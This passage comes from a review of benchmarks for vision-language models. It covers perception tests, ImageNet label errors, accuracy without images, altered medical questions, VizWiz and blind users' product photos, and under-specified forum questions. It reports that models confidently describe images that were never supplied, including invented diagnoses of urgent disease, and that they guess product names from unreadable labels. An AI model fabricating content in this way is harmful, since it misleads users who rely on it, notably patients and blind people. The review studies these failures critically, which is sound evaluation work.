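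Zhao and colleagues also followed each question separately through each series of models. In 30.7% of these question-series pairs, average accuracy across all model and image sizes was below 20%. For these low-accuracy pairs, going from the quarter of configurations that used the least compute to the quarter that used the most raised the probability of the correct option by only 0.014, compared with 0.239 for questions of medium difficulty.

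Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why models consistently score below 20%. The models may repeatedly choose the same wrong option, or the answer key may be wrong. Only the first is a fault in the models, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be able to answer some of the questions these models never got right.

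The number of visual tokens rises steeply with image size in the open QwenVL models but barely changes in the open InternVL models. When compute is limited to a fixed amount, Zhao and colleagues recommend using it for higher-resolution images with QwenVL and for a larger language model with InternVL.

There is less evidence on counting and spatial relations for newer models, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's table scores them separately. Roboflow's *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares the two models on five of Roboflow's own vision tasks. Astra averaged 83.4%, second among 63 models, and Sol averaged 72.4%, eighteenth. The biggest difference was on the reasoning task, where Astra scored 87.2% and Sol 66.0%. If the average weights the five tasks equally, Astra's lead on the other four averaged about 8.5 points. Roboflow sells computer-vision software, so its tasks probably resemble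 its customers' work more than an academic benchmark would.

### Tests of basic perception

Some researchers suspected that models did well on expert questions by relying on knowledge and language, and would fail at tasks people do without thinking. Three tests seemed to confirm this.

BLINK, by Fu and colleagues (2024), turns 14 classic computer vision problems into multiple-choice questions. In one task, the test-taker sees two marked points in a photograph and chooses the one closer to the camera. In another, the test-taker sees a marked point on an object and chooses the same spot from several points in a second photograph. People scored 95.7% and GPT-4V scored 51.3%, not far above the 38.1% expected from guessing.

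*Vision language models are blind*, by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues (2024), uses even simpler pictures. Its seven tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting how many times two lines cross, and identifying the circled letter in a word. Four leading models averaged about 58% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got about three-quarters right. Judging whether circles overlap doesn't require expert knowledge, so these errors are much more direct evidence of poor vision than a wrong diagnosis is.

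BabyVision, from January 2026, has 388 puzzles that depend as little as possible on language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the odd shape in a group. Adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds.

None of the three appears in the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so readers have to judge from related results whether the gap has closed. The evidence of progress is strongest for the skills tested in *Vision language models are blind*. A model that hits 93% of tiny targets on ScreenSpot-Pro can locate small shapes precisely, and one that transcribes string quartets fairly well can usually tell whether an oval touches a line. The models that failed on circles in 2024 could do neither.

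The evidence is more mixed for BLINK's questions about depth and viewpoint. The small Qwen model in GeoReader did well on questions about scenes photographed from several viewpoints, but only after it was specially trained to use camera positions and depth.

BabyVision had the largest recent gap between models and people. Its best published score at launch came from a model released in November 2025, and the best result on ScreenSpot-Pro has risen by 20 points since then. A similar gain on BabyVision would still leave models more than 20 points behind adults. Haznitrama and colleagues also reported weak results on picture puzzles, which fits the BabyVision result, but they tested models of the same generation.

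### Naming objects

Kosmos-1 correctly named 4.0% of ImageNet photographs when it could answer freely and 38.1% when it had to choose from the 1,000 category names. Later models do far better, but two studies disagree about how well they use the information from their vision encoders.

*Blinded by Language* compares multimodal language models with the vision encoders inside them. On object recognition, the full models were 10 to 15% less accurate than their own encoders. This is surprising because everything a language model learns about a picture comes through the encoder. Either useful information gets lost before the model answers, or the model recognises the object but doesn't give the name the test expects. The paper attributes part of the deficit to formatting errors and failures to follow instructions. The full models did better than the encoders on counting and on relations between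 objects.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, a paper from the CVPR conference of 2026, investigated how much of such a deficit comes from the test. They compared three ways of asking a model what is in an ImageNet photograph:

- **Multiple choice.** The model picks from four names. This flatters the model, because random wrong options are easy to rule out. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% when the wrong options were categories that a good classifier tends to confuse with the right one.
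- **Closed world.** The prompt contains all 1,000 names. Models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list, which earlier studies marked as wrong. LLaVA-OneVision did this for 26.8% of the images and GPT-4o for 5.3%.
- **Open world.** The model answers in its own words, and a text encoder finds the category name with the most similar vector. An answer of "laptop computer", for example, would count as "laptop".

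LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% in the closed-world test, which gives the model a list of possible answers, and 62.0% in the open-world test, which doesn't. Both tests used the same photographs and answer key. GPT-4o did better with the list, so no single method is fair to every model. The order of the images and the number in each request also affected the results.

The other problem was ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has only one, although many contain several of the listed objects. Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 images from 625 categories and list every category that applied. About 38% of the images needed more than one label. For about 14%, the original label was wrong, including the 4% that showed nothing from any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

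A model that gave only answers these annotators accepted would therefore score about 86% on the original labels. EVA-02, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, scores 90.1%, so it must have learned some of the dataset's mistakes. On single-object images where the original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right 27% of the time and GPT-4o 38%.

With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and EVA-02's stayed at 90%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. The new scoring counts any answer as correct for images with no valid label, which slightly raises every model's accuracy. Excluding those images, the gap is 8.0 points.

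These results also allow a rough check of *Blinded by Language*. Qwen3-VL's vision encoder started out as a version of SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, and LLaVA-OneVision's started out as the original SigLIP. Kisel and colleagues tested both encoders on their own. The table shows how many points each multimodal model fell short of its encoder:

| Test | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
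| Original labels, closed world | 19.4 | 39.0 |
| Original labels, open world | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| New labels, open world | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Only images with one undisputed label, open world | 14.2 | 20.7 |

Asking the questions in a better way and using better labels together removed about half or more of the measured deficit. Kisel and colleagues conclude that much of the weakness other studies reported came from evaluation flaws like these, and the first three rows support this conclusion.

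Labelling errors can't explain the shortfall in the last row, which covers only the 16,177 photographs for which the old and new annotators agreed on a single label. Qwen3-VL still trailed its encoder by 14.2 points on these. Part of the improvement in the third row comes from giving credit for any of several objects. The deficit reported in *Blinded by Language* is therefore probably real, but its size depends so much on the test that "10 to 15%" shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of these models. Qwen3-VL's developers also trained its encoder further, so the comparison with SigLIP 2 is not exact.

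All the multimodal models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may name objects considerably better than these figures suggest. Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o because problems with OpenAI's interface made GPT-5 hard to test reliably. The new labels also contain mistakes. When annotators rechecked difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time.

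## Experiments that remove or alter the image or the answer options

Some of the flaws that Kisel and colleagues found in ImageNet tests made models look worse at recognising objects than they were. Many question-answering tests instead overstate models' ability, because models can answer correctly without using the pictures. The simplest check is to withhold the pictures and see how far the score falls.

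### Language priors and paired photographs

A program that saw only the questions in the first VQA dataset could get most of the best system's score. "Yes" was correct especially often, probably because the workers who wrote the questions could see the photographs and tended to ask about things that were there.

In 2017, Goyal and colleagues released VQAv2 to weaken these language priors. They paired photographs that look alike but call for different answers to the same question. For "How many slices of pizza are there?", one photograph might show a pizza cut into eight slices and the other might show one cut into six. A model that doesn't use the photographs has to give the same answer both times, so it can be right at most once. If every question had such a pair and every photograph had a single correct answer, no model could score above 50% without using the photographs.

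That is still a high upper limit for a model that isn't given the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also describes a stricter approach from 2018, which gave the test data a different pattern of questions and answers from the training data. Models that had learned the training pattern did badly on the test.

Newer benchmarks such as MMMU-Pro don't pair their images in this way. For these, researchers measure image-free accuracy, which is a model's accuracy when the images are withheld.

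### Descriptions of images that didn't exist

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford wrote 200 questions across 20 topics and sent them to models without any image. One question was "What is the license plate number shown?" GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average.

When asked about a number plate without being given an image, Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was BYR 3342, from Texas. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, again with no image, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with plausible anatomical detail. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. The model invents the whole image, whereas hallucination usually means adding a false detail to a real one.

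The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. Telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised it to 90–100% for most of them. The companies' own chat apps reported the missing image more often, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment brought the mirages back.

The invented medical images also tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image, including chest X-rays and photographs of moles. Its answers included many urgent conditions, such as heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt stated that an image was attached, so the test realistically imitates a failed upload, but not a user who forgot to attach anything.

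### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks without the images, and computed

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks and was near the top of that range for medical ones. *MMGist* (2026) also reports high accuracy without images, at 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams.

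GPT-5.1's results on MMMU-Pro show how the ratio works. It got 829 of the 1,730 questions right without images, or 47.9%, and 76.0% with them:

$$\frac{0.479}{0.760} \approx 0.63$$

This exaggerates how much GPT-5.1 could work out from the text. Asadi and colleagues used a version of MMMU-Pro with four options per question, so random guessing gets 25% and a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting the 25% from both accuracies gives

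$$\frac{0.479 - 0.25}{0.760 - 0.25} = \frac{0.229}{0.510} \approx 0.45$$

So GPT-5.1 kept about 45% of its above-chance accuracy, which is still a lot for a visual test.

Correcting for guessing also reverses one of the paper's main claims for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues report that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images, and images added 28.1 points. Guessing would account for 25 points of the score without images, leaving 22.9, which is less than the images added.

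Chance matters even more on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark with 430 yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would get a mirage score of 71%. This may partly explain why mirage scores were so high on the medical benchmarks.

The MMMU-Pro figures may have another problem. Gemini 3 Pro's with-image score of 81.0% matches the one reported at its launch, and MMMU-Pro scores normally average the harder ten-option and image-only versions. If the with-image scores came from those versions and the image-free scores came from the four-option version, even 45% is too high.

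Asadi and colleagues also compared removing the image without comment with telling the model that it was missing and asking for a best guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when told. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. They suggest that a model which behaves as if it can see the image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when asked to guess. The cause is uncertain, but researchers who ask models to guess will probably underestimate how many questions the models can answer from the text.

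### Where the right answers come from

A model can answer without the image because it knows the subject or because it has learned patterns in the test's questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a way to distinguish these two causes. They trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every question. If the training improves the model's score, the questions must contain patterns that a model can learn without the images.

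Training raised the text-only model's score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". The model gained 13.1 points on CV-Bench, where books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them. It gained nothing on MMMU, although GPT-4o got 52.3% of that benchmark's multiple-choice questions right without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's success on MMMU without images comes mostly from general knowledge.

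*Mirage* reports an extreme case of a model learning patterns in a benchmark's text. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, the model beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

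The small model was trained on 100,000 questions produced in the same way as the test, so its score doesn't show that it reads X-rays better than a radiologist. The result seriously undermines ReXVQA, because a model can score highly on it without looking at an X-ray. It is much weaker evidence about the general-purpose models, which may well have used the X-rays and scored lower because they were less familiar with the test's patterns.

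Training itself gives models little reason to look at a picture when the text is enough. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores images. The difference in their training loss is

$$L_{\text{text only}} - L_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where the right-hand side is the information that the image *V* adds about the answer *A* once the question *Q* is known. Suppose the text alone lets a model give "yellow" a probability of 95% for a banana, and the image raises this to 99%. Looking then lowers the loss by only 0.04. If the text left it at 50%, looking would save 0.68, about seventeen times as much.

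Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so models never learn how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with a refusal as the target answer. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the mirage rate on blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. But the models also sometimes refused to answer when given the correct image, at rates of 3.5–25% in four runs of one model.

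### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a filter for comparing models on an existing benchmark. It runs every model without images, removes each question that at least one model got right, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored.

Without images, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 829, 858 and 772 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions. The filter removed the 1,302 questions (75%) that at least one model got right, leaving 428.

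It would be a mistake to conclude that three-quarters of MMMU-Pro doesn't need images. A question survives only if all three models get it wrong. If they all guessed independently among four options, the share removed would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 = \tfrac{37}{64} \approx 58\%$$

If ten models guessed at random, the filter would remove 94% of the questions. Real models often make the same guess, which lowers the share removed by chance, but the filter clearly discards many good questions. Asadi and colleagues also filtered two medical and biological benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, which have five options per question. Guessing would remove 49% of the questions in each, while B-Clean removed 74% from MedXpertQA-MM and 77% from MicroVQA.

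The scores on the remaining questions are good evidence that the models use images. A model that repeated its image-free answers would score zero, since the filter kept only questions it had got wrong without the image. The three models scored between 67% and 73% on MMMU-Pro. On MicroVQA they scored only 15–23%, about what they would get by guessing again, so the images helped little with the remaining questions there.

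Asadi and colleagues accept that models use images and that some high scores are valid. They also say that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering. Even those comparisons need care, because the differences can be small. Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, but on MMMU-Pro the change was Gemini 2.5 Pro overtaking GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions.

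A fairer way to test a filter is to compare it with removing the same number of questions at random. Brown and colleagues did this for their own filters. On VSI-Bench, they removed the 54% of questions with the most predictable answers. For a model trained on similar questions, this widened the gap between scores with and without video from 12.4 points to 16.7, while random removal left it at 12.4. On MMMU, removing 100 questions that their text-only model had learned to predict changed the gap no more than random removal did. Filtering out predictable patterns has little effect when models succeed through knowledge.

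### Medical questions with altered options and images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) altered the questions in more ways. It used multiple-choice cases from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, each with a short description of a patient and one or more images.

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* cases, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* ones. Doctors who reviewed the benchmarks had judged most *JAMA* questions answerable from the text. A high score on the *JAMA* questions may show that a model is good at medicine, but it is little evidence that the model can read a scan.

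Gu and colleagues then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing gets 20%. GPT-5's results were:

| Change to the options | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| All four wrong options replaced by unrelated ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

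GPT-5 got 37.7% without the images on questions that supposedly required them. In the last row, its image-free accuracy fell to chance when the wrong options came from unrelated questions, so the original options must have given it much of its help. GPT-5 may have memorised some of these published questions. It may also have used the fact that people often write wrong options by varying the right one. If four of five options are skin infections and two of those involve the same fungus, a test-taker can make a decent guess without seeing the rash.

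With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The pictures and questions hadn't changed, so neither figure measures only the model's ability to read medical images. Kisel and colleagues found the same effect on ImageNet, where random wrong options made the test much easier.

Shuffling the answer options had small and mixed effects. Without images, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly after shuffling, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on an answer's position. With images, it answered eight more correctly, which they think may be chance. The two changes are so close in size that it is hard to treat only one as meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 showed the same pattern, but the smaller o4-mini was unaffected without images and did slightly worse with them.

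The "Unknown" option let models decline to guess. Most scored higher with it, by about the amount expected from guessing among four options rather than five. GPT-4o was the exception throughout. It refused to answer most of the 175 questions without an image and so scored 3.4%. A patient would want a model to refuse in that situation, but it means that a low score without images can reflect caution as well as a lack of clues in the text.

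The number of options affects accuracy on ordinary pictures too. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 192 questions from four benchmarks, once with two options and once with the original two to five. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, fell from 89.7% to 80.3%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B, from 2023, fell from 70.0% to 42.5%. Random guessing scores about 25 points lower with the original options. After correcting for that, LLaVA lost over 40% of its above-chance accuracy and GPT-6 Luna lost about 7%. Two-option questions therefore understate the difference between a weak model and a strong one.

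For 40 NEJM questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that matched one of the wrong options, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers.

The results also suggest that GPT-5 made some use of the new images. If it had ignored them and repeated its old answers, the 83.3% that had been right would now be wrong, and it could have scored at most 16.7%. It scored 51.7%, so in at least 35% of cases it changed its answer to fit the new image. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may be harder to interpret than the originals. Testing doctors on both versions could have shown how much harder, but the paper reports no such comparison.

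### Covering or replacing the object

A model can also ignore a picture it does receive. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes, researchers can't detect this from the answer alone, so they have to compare it with the answer the model gives when the image is missing or altered.

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, made such comparisons for seven open models, mostly on POPE, a hallucination test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture. They first deleted visual tokens at random before the language model received them. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%.

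This result is less alarming because, as Lan and colleagues point out, the encoder has already mixed information between patches before the tokens are removed. The remaining tokens therefore still describe much of the picture, as they did in Gemma 3 after most of its tokens were discarded.

Lan and colleagues therefore also altered the photographs. Blacking out three-quarters of the image lowered POPE accuracy from 94–98% to 76–81%. They consider this a small drop for so much damage, but guessing gets 50% on yes/no questions. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, fell from 46 points above chance to 31, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. Many objects are also large enough to recognise from a visible corner.

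The more informative experiments targeted the object in the question. The researchers took pictures that did contain it and covered either its exact outline or a whole box around it. In a third version, they had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often four of the models still said that the object was there:

| Model | Original | Outline covered | Box covered | Object replaced |
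|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

A "yes" to a covered object can be reasonable. If a baseball player has a black, glove-shaped patch over one hand, there is very probably a glove under it. All four models said "yes" less often when the box hid the shape as well. Even then, the rest of the scene is legitimate evidence, and people routinely use it to recognise things that are partly hidden.

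That defence doesn't work for the replaced objects. If a teapot has replaced the glove, the teapot is visible, and "yes" is wrong unless there is another glove in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 35%. These models evidently answered from what such scenes usually contain rather than from the image, though LLaVA, the oldest of the four, did so more often.

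Accuracy can also hide a loss of confidence. Lan and colleagues measured the margin

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

If the probability of "yes" drops from 99% to 70%, the margin shrinks from 4.6 to 0.8, but the answer and the score stay the same. Covering the object reduced the margin even when the answer didn't change, so the object influenced the models more than their accuracy showed.

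People can also answer many questions from a rough impression. Kang and colleagues showed 100 online participants pictures from ten benchmarks, with two options per question. Those who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and learned the question only afterwards got 66.9% right. Those who saw the question first and had unlimited time got 81.0% right. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than the first group, and six scored higher than the second.

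Picture size probably mattered too. The pictures in this experiment were at most 6.7 inches wide, and participants couldn't zoom in. On V\*Bench, which has tiny targets in large photographs, people scored 60.6% even with unlimited time, compared with the 99% published for the original test.

### Why some scores collapse without images

All seven models in *Seeing without Looking* fell to between 50% and 57% on POPE when they had no image at all, while the models in *Mirage* stayed well above chance. The difference comes mainly from the questions. The last column below gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept without images:

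| Test | Model | Guessing | No images | With images | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Qwen3-VL-32B | 50% | 50% | 96% | 0% |
| HumanVQA | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 55.2% | 93.5% | 12% |
| NEJM, image required | GPT-5 | 20% | 37.7% | 66.3% | 38% |
| A-OKVQA | Qwen3-VL-32B | 25% | 51% | 90% | 40% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 45% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
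| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 57% |

The question "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" gives almost no clue to its answer, however much the model knows about baseball. But a medical question may include the patient's age, symptoms and history, and a knowledgeable reader can often use these to narrow down the diagnosis without seeing the image.

A lack of knowledge does not seem to explain the open models' results. Qwen3-VL-32B, which appears twice in the table, kept nothing on POPE but 40% on A-OKVQA, whose questions call for general knowledge and have four options. Lan and colleagues describe all their models as near chance without images, which is true of POPE but not of A-OKVQA.

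Newer models also score close to chance without images when the text reveals little about the answer. On the 960 two-option questions in HumanVQA, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna scored 55.2% and 54.3% without images, compared with 93.5% and 88.4% with them. More knowledge doesn't help much when a question is purely about what is in the picture.

### Rewording the question

Different benchmarks use different images as well as different questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the questions. To keep the images the same, Singla and colleagues took 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Three drew on the original question in some way. For the fourth, Gemini received only the image, so the wording was not based on any existing test.

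All eleven models did worst on the fourth kind of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64.6% on the original questions and 31.6% on these, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues report that the open models did worst, but in their results the highest score on these questions, 42.0%, came from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

The fall doesn't prove that models had been guessing from the old wording, because the new questions were also harder. Gemini had been prompted to make them extremely challenging. It often got them wrong itself, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of its reference answers.

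The image-free results are easier to interpret. Singla and colleagues withheld the pictures from six of the open models, which then got only 1–9% right. Even on the original questions, they scored 5–9%, compared with 40–69% with the pictures. The models had to write their own answers, so they had no list of options to guess from or search for clues. For budget reasons, the researchers did not run the proprietary models without images, and those models may have enough background knowledge to do better.

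Singla and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on these questions, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. On 200 questions from other sources, its accuracy rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. They take this as evidence that training can reduce reliance on language priors, but the gain could also come from better reasoning or clearer presentation of answers. Comparing the trained model's scores with and without images would test reliance on language priors more directly.

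## Tests built from real users' questions and photographs

One way to make a test more realistic is to collect questions and photographs from people who wanted an answer. VQAv2 and most newer benchmarks use questions written for the test. *WorldBench* (2026), for example, contains 2,000 such questions that leading models got wrong. A low score on a test like this partly reflects how its developers chose the questions.

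### VizWiz

The best-known test made from users' own material is VizWiz. It began as a phone app, released in 2011, that let blind people photograph something and record a spoken question about it. Over four years, 11,045 people asked roughly 72,000 questions. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) made a dataset from the questions that users had agreed to share. They removed photographs with private details, such as faces, addresses and prescriptions, and published 31,173 questions, each with ten new answers from sighted online workers.

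Gurari and colleagues compared VizWiz with 14 earlier datasets. All 14 took their images from existing collections or computer graphics, and none of their questions came from people who needed the answers. VizWiz questions came from blind people, who couldn't check whether the object was in the frame or a finger was over the lens. The most common question was "What is this?" Others were about expiry dates, oven settings or the type of soup in a can. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the annotators said that the question couldn't be answered from the photograph.

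Systems trained on VQAv2 scored about 14% on VizWiz, while people scored 75% by the same measure. The systems did poorly partly because they chose from the 3,000 most common answers in VQAv2, which included only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz. Further training on VizWiz raised the best result to 47.5%.

Most of that improvement came from learning to abstain. For this system, accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "unanswerable" rose from 6.0% to 77.6%. These made up 34.6% of the dataset, so they contributed

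$$0.346 \times (77.6 - 6.0) \approx 25 \text{ points}$$

of a total gain of 34. On the large group of questions that includes "What is this?", accuracy rose only from 14% to 29%. Recognising a useless photograph is valuable, since the user can take another one, but it is a different skill from reading a label. The overall score combines the two, which makes results such as Kosmos-1's 29.2% hard to interpret.

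Removing private photographs was clearly right, but it also left out some of the things people most need help with, such as prescriptions, so the test can't measure how well a model reads them.

### What blind users want to know about products

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s trained by non-disabled people*, studied one very common use, identifying packaged products. In March 2025 they surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images, so the sample excluded anyone who had tried such tools and given up.

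About three-quarters of the respondents used AI to identify products at least once a week. Roughly two-thirds relied mostly or entirely on AI to read food labels, and 45% did so for medicine labels, although several of the tools warn against it. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% preferred AI, partly because asking another person could be embarrassing, but more than half preferred a sighted person when safety mattered most.

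Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photograph was the hardest part. Respondents thought bad framing and blur harmed the descriptions most. The mistake they encountered most often was an accurate description that left out something critical. One respondent wanted to know the colour of a lipstick and got a description with every detail except the name of the colour.

Garg and colleagues used these answers to design their test. They labelled 1,859 VizWiz photographs with the product, its brand and its variety (for example, granola bars, Select Choice, chewy with chocolate chips). A caption counted as correct only if it gave these details without a serious mistake. Four researchers marked all 7,436 captions by hand, because a caption that names the wrong soup can still score well on a metric such as CIDEr.

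### Blur, framing and rotation

The dataset contains 729 photographs without flaws and 1,130 with at least one. The table shows how often each model identified the product correctly:

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any flaw | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
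| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

GPT-4.1 led Llama by 12 points on clean photographs and by 31 on flawed ones. A benchmark of only clean photographs would have greatly understated how much the choice of model matters to a blind user.

Blur did the most harm overall. In a regression on all the captions, it lowered the odds of a correct answer by 88%, compared with 84.5% for bad framing and 79.5% for rotation. These figures sound worse than the table because odds are not the same as accuracy. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the odds are

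$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For GPT-4.1 and a clean photograph of a simple package, the regression predicts about 97% accuracy (odds of about 38 to 1). Blur lowers this to about 82% (4.5 to 1). The ranking of flaws also varied between models, with rotation the worst for Molmo and bad framing the worst for Gemini.

Among products, the models had the most trouble with packages photographed from a side full of text, such as a nutrition table. In otherwise clean photographs, a large panel of text lowered the odds of a correct answer by 43.5%. In badly framed photographs it raised the odds slightly, probably because the text helped identify a product whose name was cut off.

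Rounded labels on cans and bottles made no significant difference on their own. People in the survey did complain about them, but some wanted the instructions that run around the side of an eye-drop bottle, whereas the test only required identifying the product. Garg and colleagues couldn't reliably annotate ingredients or expiry dates from the photographs, so the 98% doesn't cover those details.

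The clean and flawed photographs show different products, which could explain some of the gap. That difference is unlikely to explain a 24-point drop, since the researchers could identify everything in both groups. They also describe two nearly identical photographs of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, both blurred and turned sideways. All four models failed when half of the "M" was outside the frame, and three succeeded when the whole letter was visible.

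GPT-4.1's 75% also differs from its success rate in daily life. The researchers kept only photographs that at least three of five online workers could describe. VizWiz has also been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on some of these pictures. Both would make the score too high. On the other hand, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle blur better.

The models often guessed when they couldn't read a label. Gemini described a can of kidney beans in a blurred photo as sliced strawberries in syrup. In a photo of a Sprite Zero pack with the word "Sprite" out of frame, three models identified the drink as Pepsi and one as Dr Pepper. The prompt included an instruction to avoid vague language, which may have encouraged guessing. An app that allowed descriptions such as "a blue pack of some zero-sugar drink" might produce fewer such errors.

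### Questions that leave things out

People's questions can be as unclear as their photographs. An under-specified question leaves out information that the asker expects the image or the situation to supply. For example, "How do I remove this?" can't be understood without knowing what "this" is.

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) built the HAERAE-Vision benchmark from 653 such questions, which people had posted with pictures on Korean online forums. They also wrote a second version of each question that included the missing information. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about the metal fitting left behind after someone takes a white hook off the ceiling.

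A language model marked each answer against a checklist of one to five points, with half marks for a point that the answer partly met. Choi and colleagues also let two of the models search the web:

| Model | Original question | Original, with search | Rewritten question | Rewritten, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 51.1% | 53.0% | 56.7% |
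| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | – | 43.0% | – |

Rewriting the question raised GPT-5's score by 9.6 points and doubled the score of GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model. Choi and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from under-specified questions rather than the models' lack of ability. They also argue that web search can't make up for what users leave out.

The original scores are a poor estimate of how often these models fail in use. Choi and colleagues started with 86,052 questions and removed those that three older models could already answer fairly well. That step alone eliminated 87.6% of the questions that had reached it. Suppose that GPT-5 would have scored 80% on the eliminated questions and 48% on the rest. Its average over both groups would then be

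$$0.876 \times 80\% + 0.124 \times 48\% \approx 76\%$$

The 80% is an assumption, but it illustrates how much the filter can matter. Forum questions are probably harder than average even before filtering, because people often ask strangers only after easier ways of finding an answer have failed.

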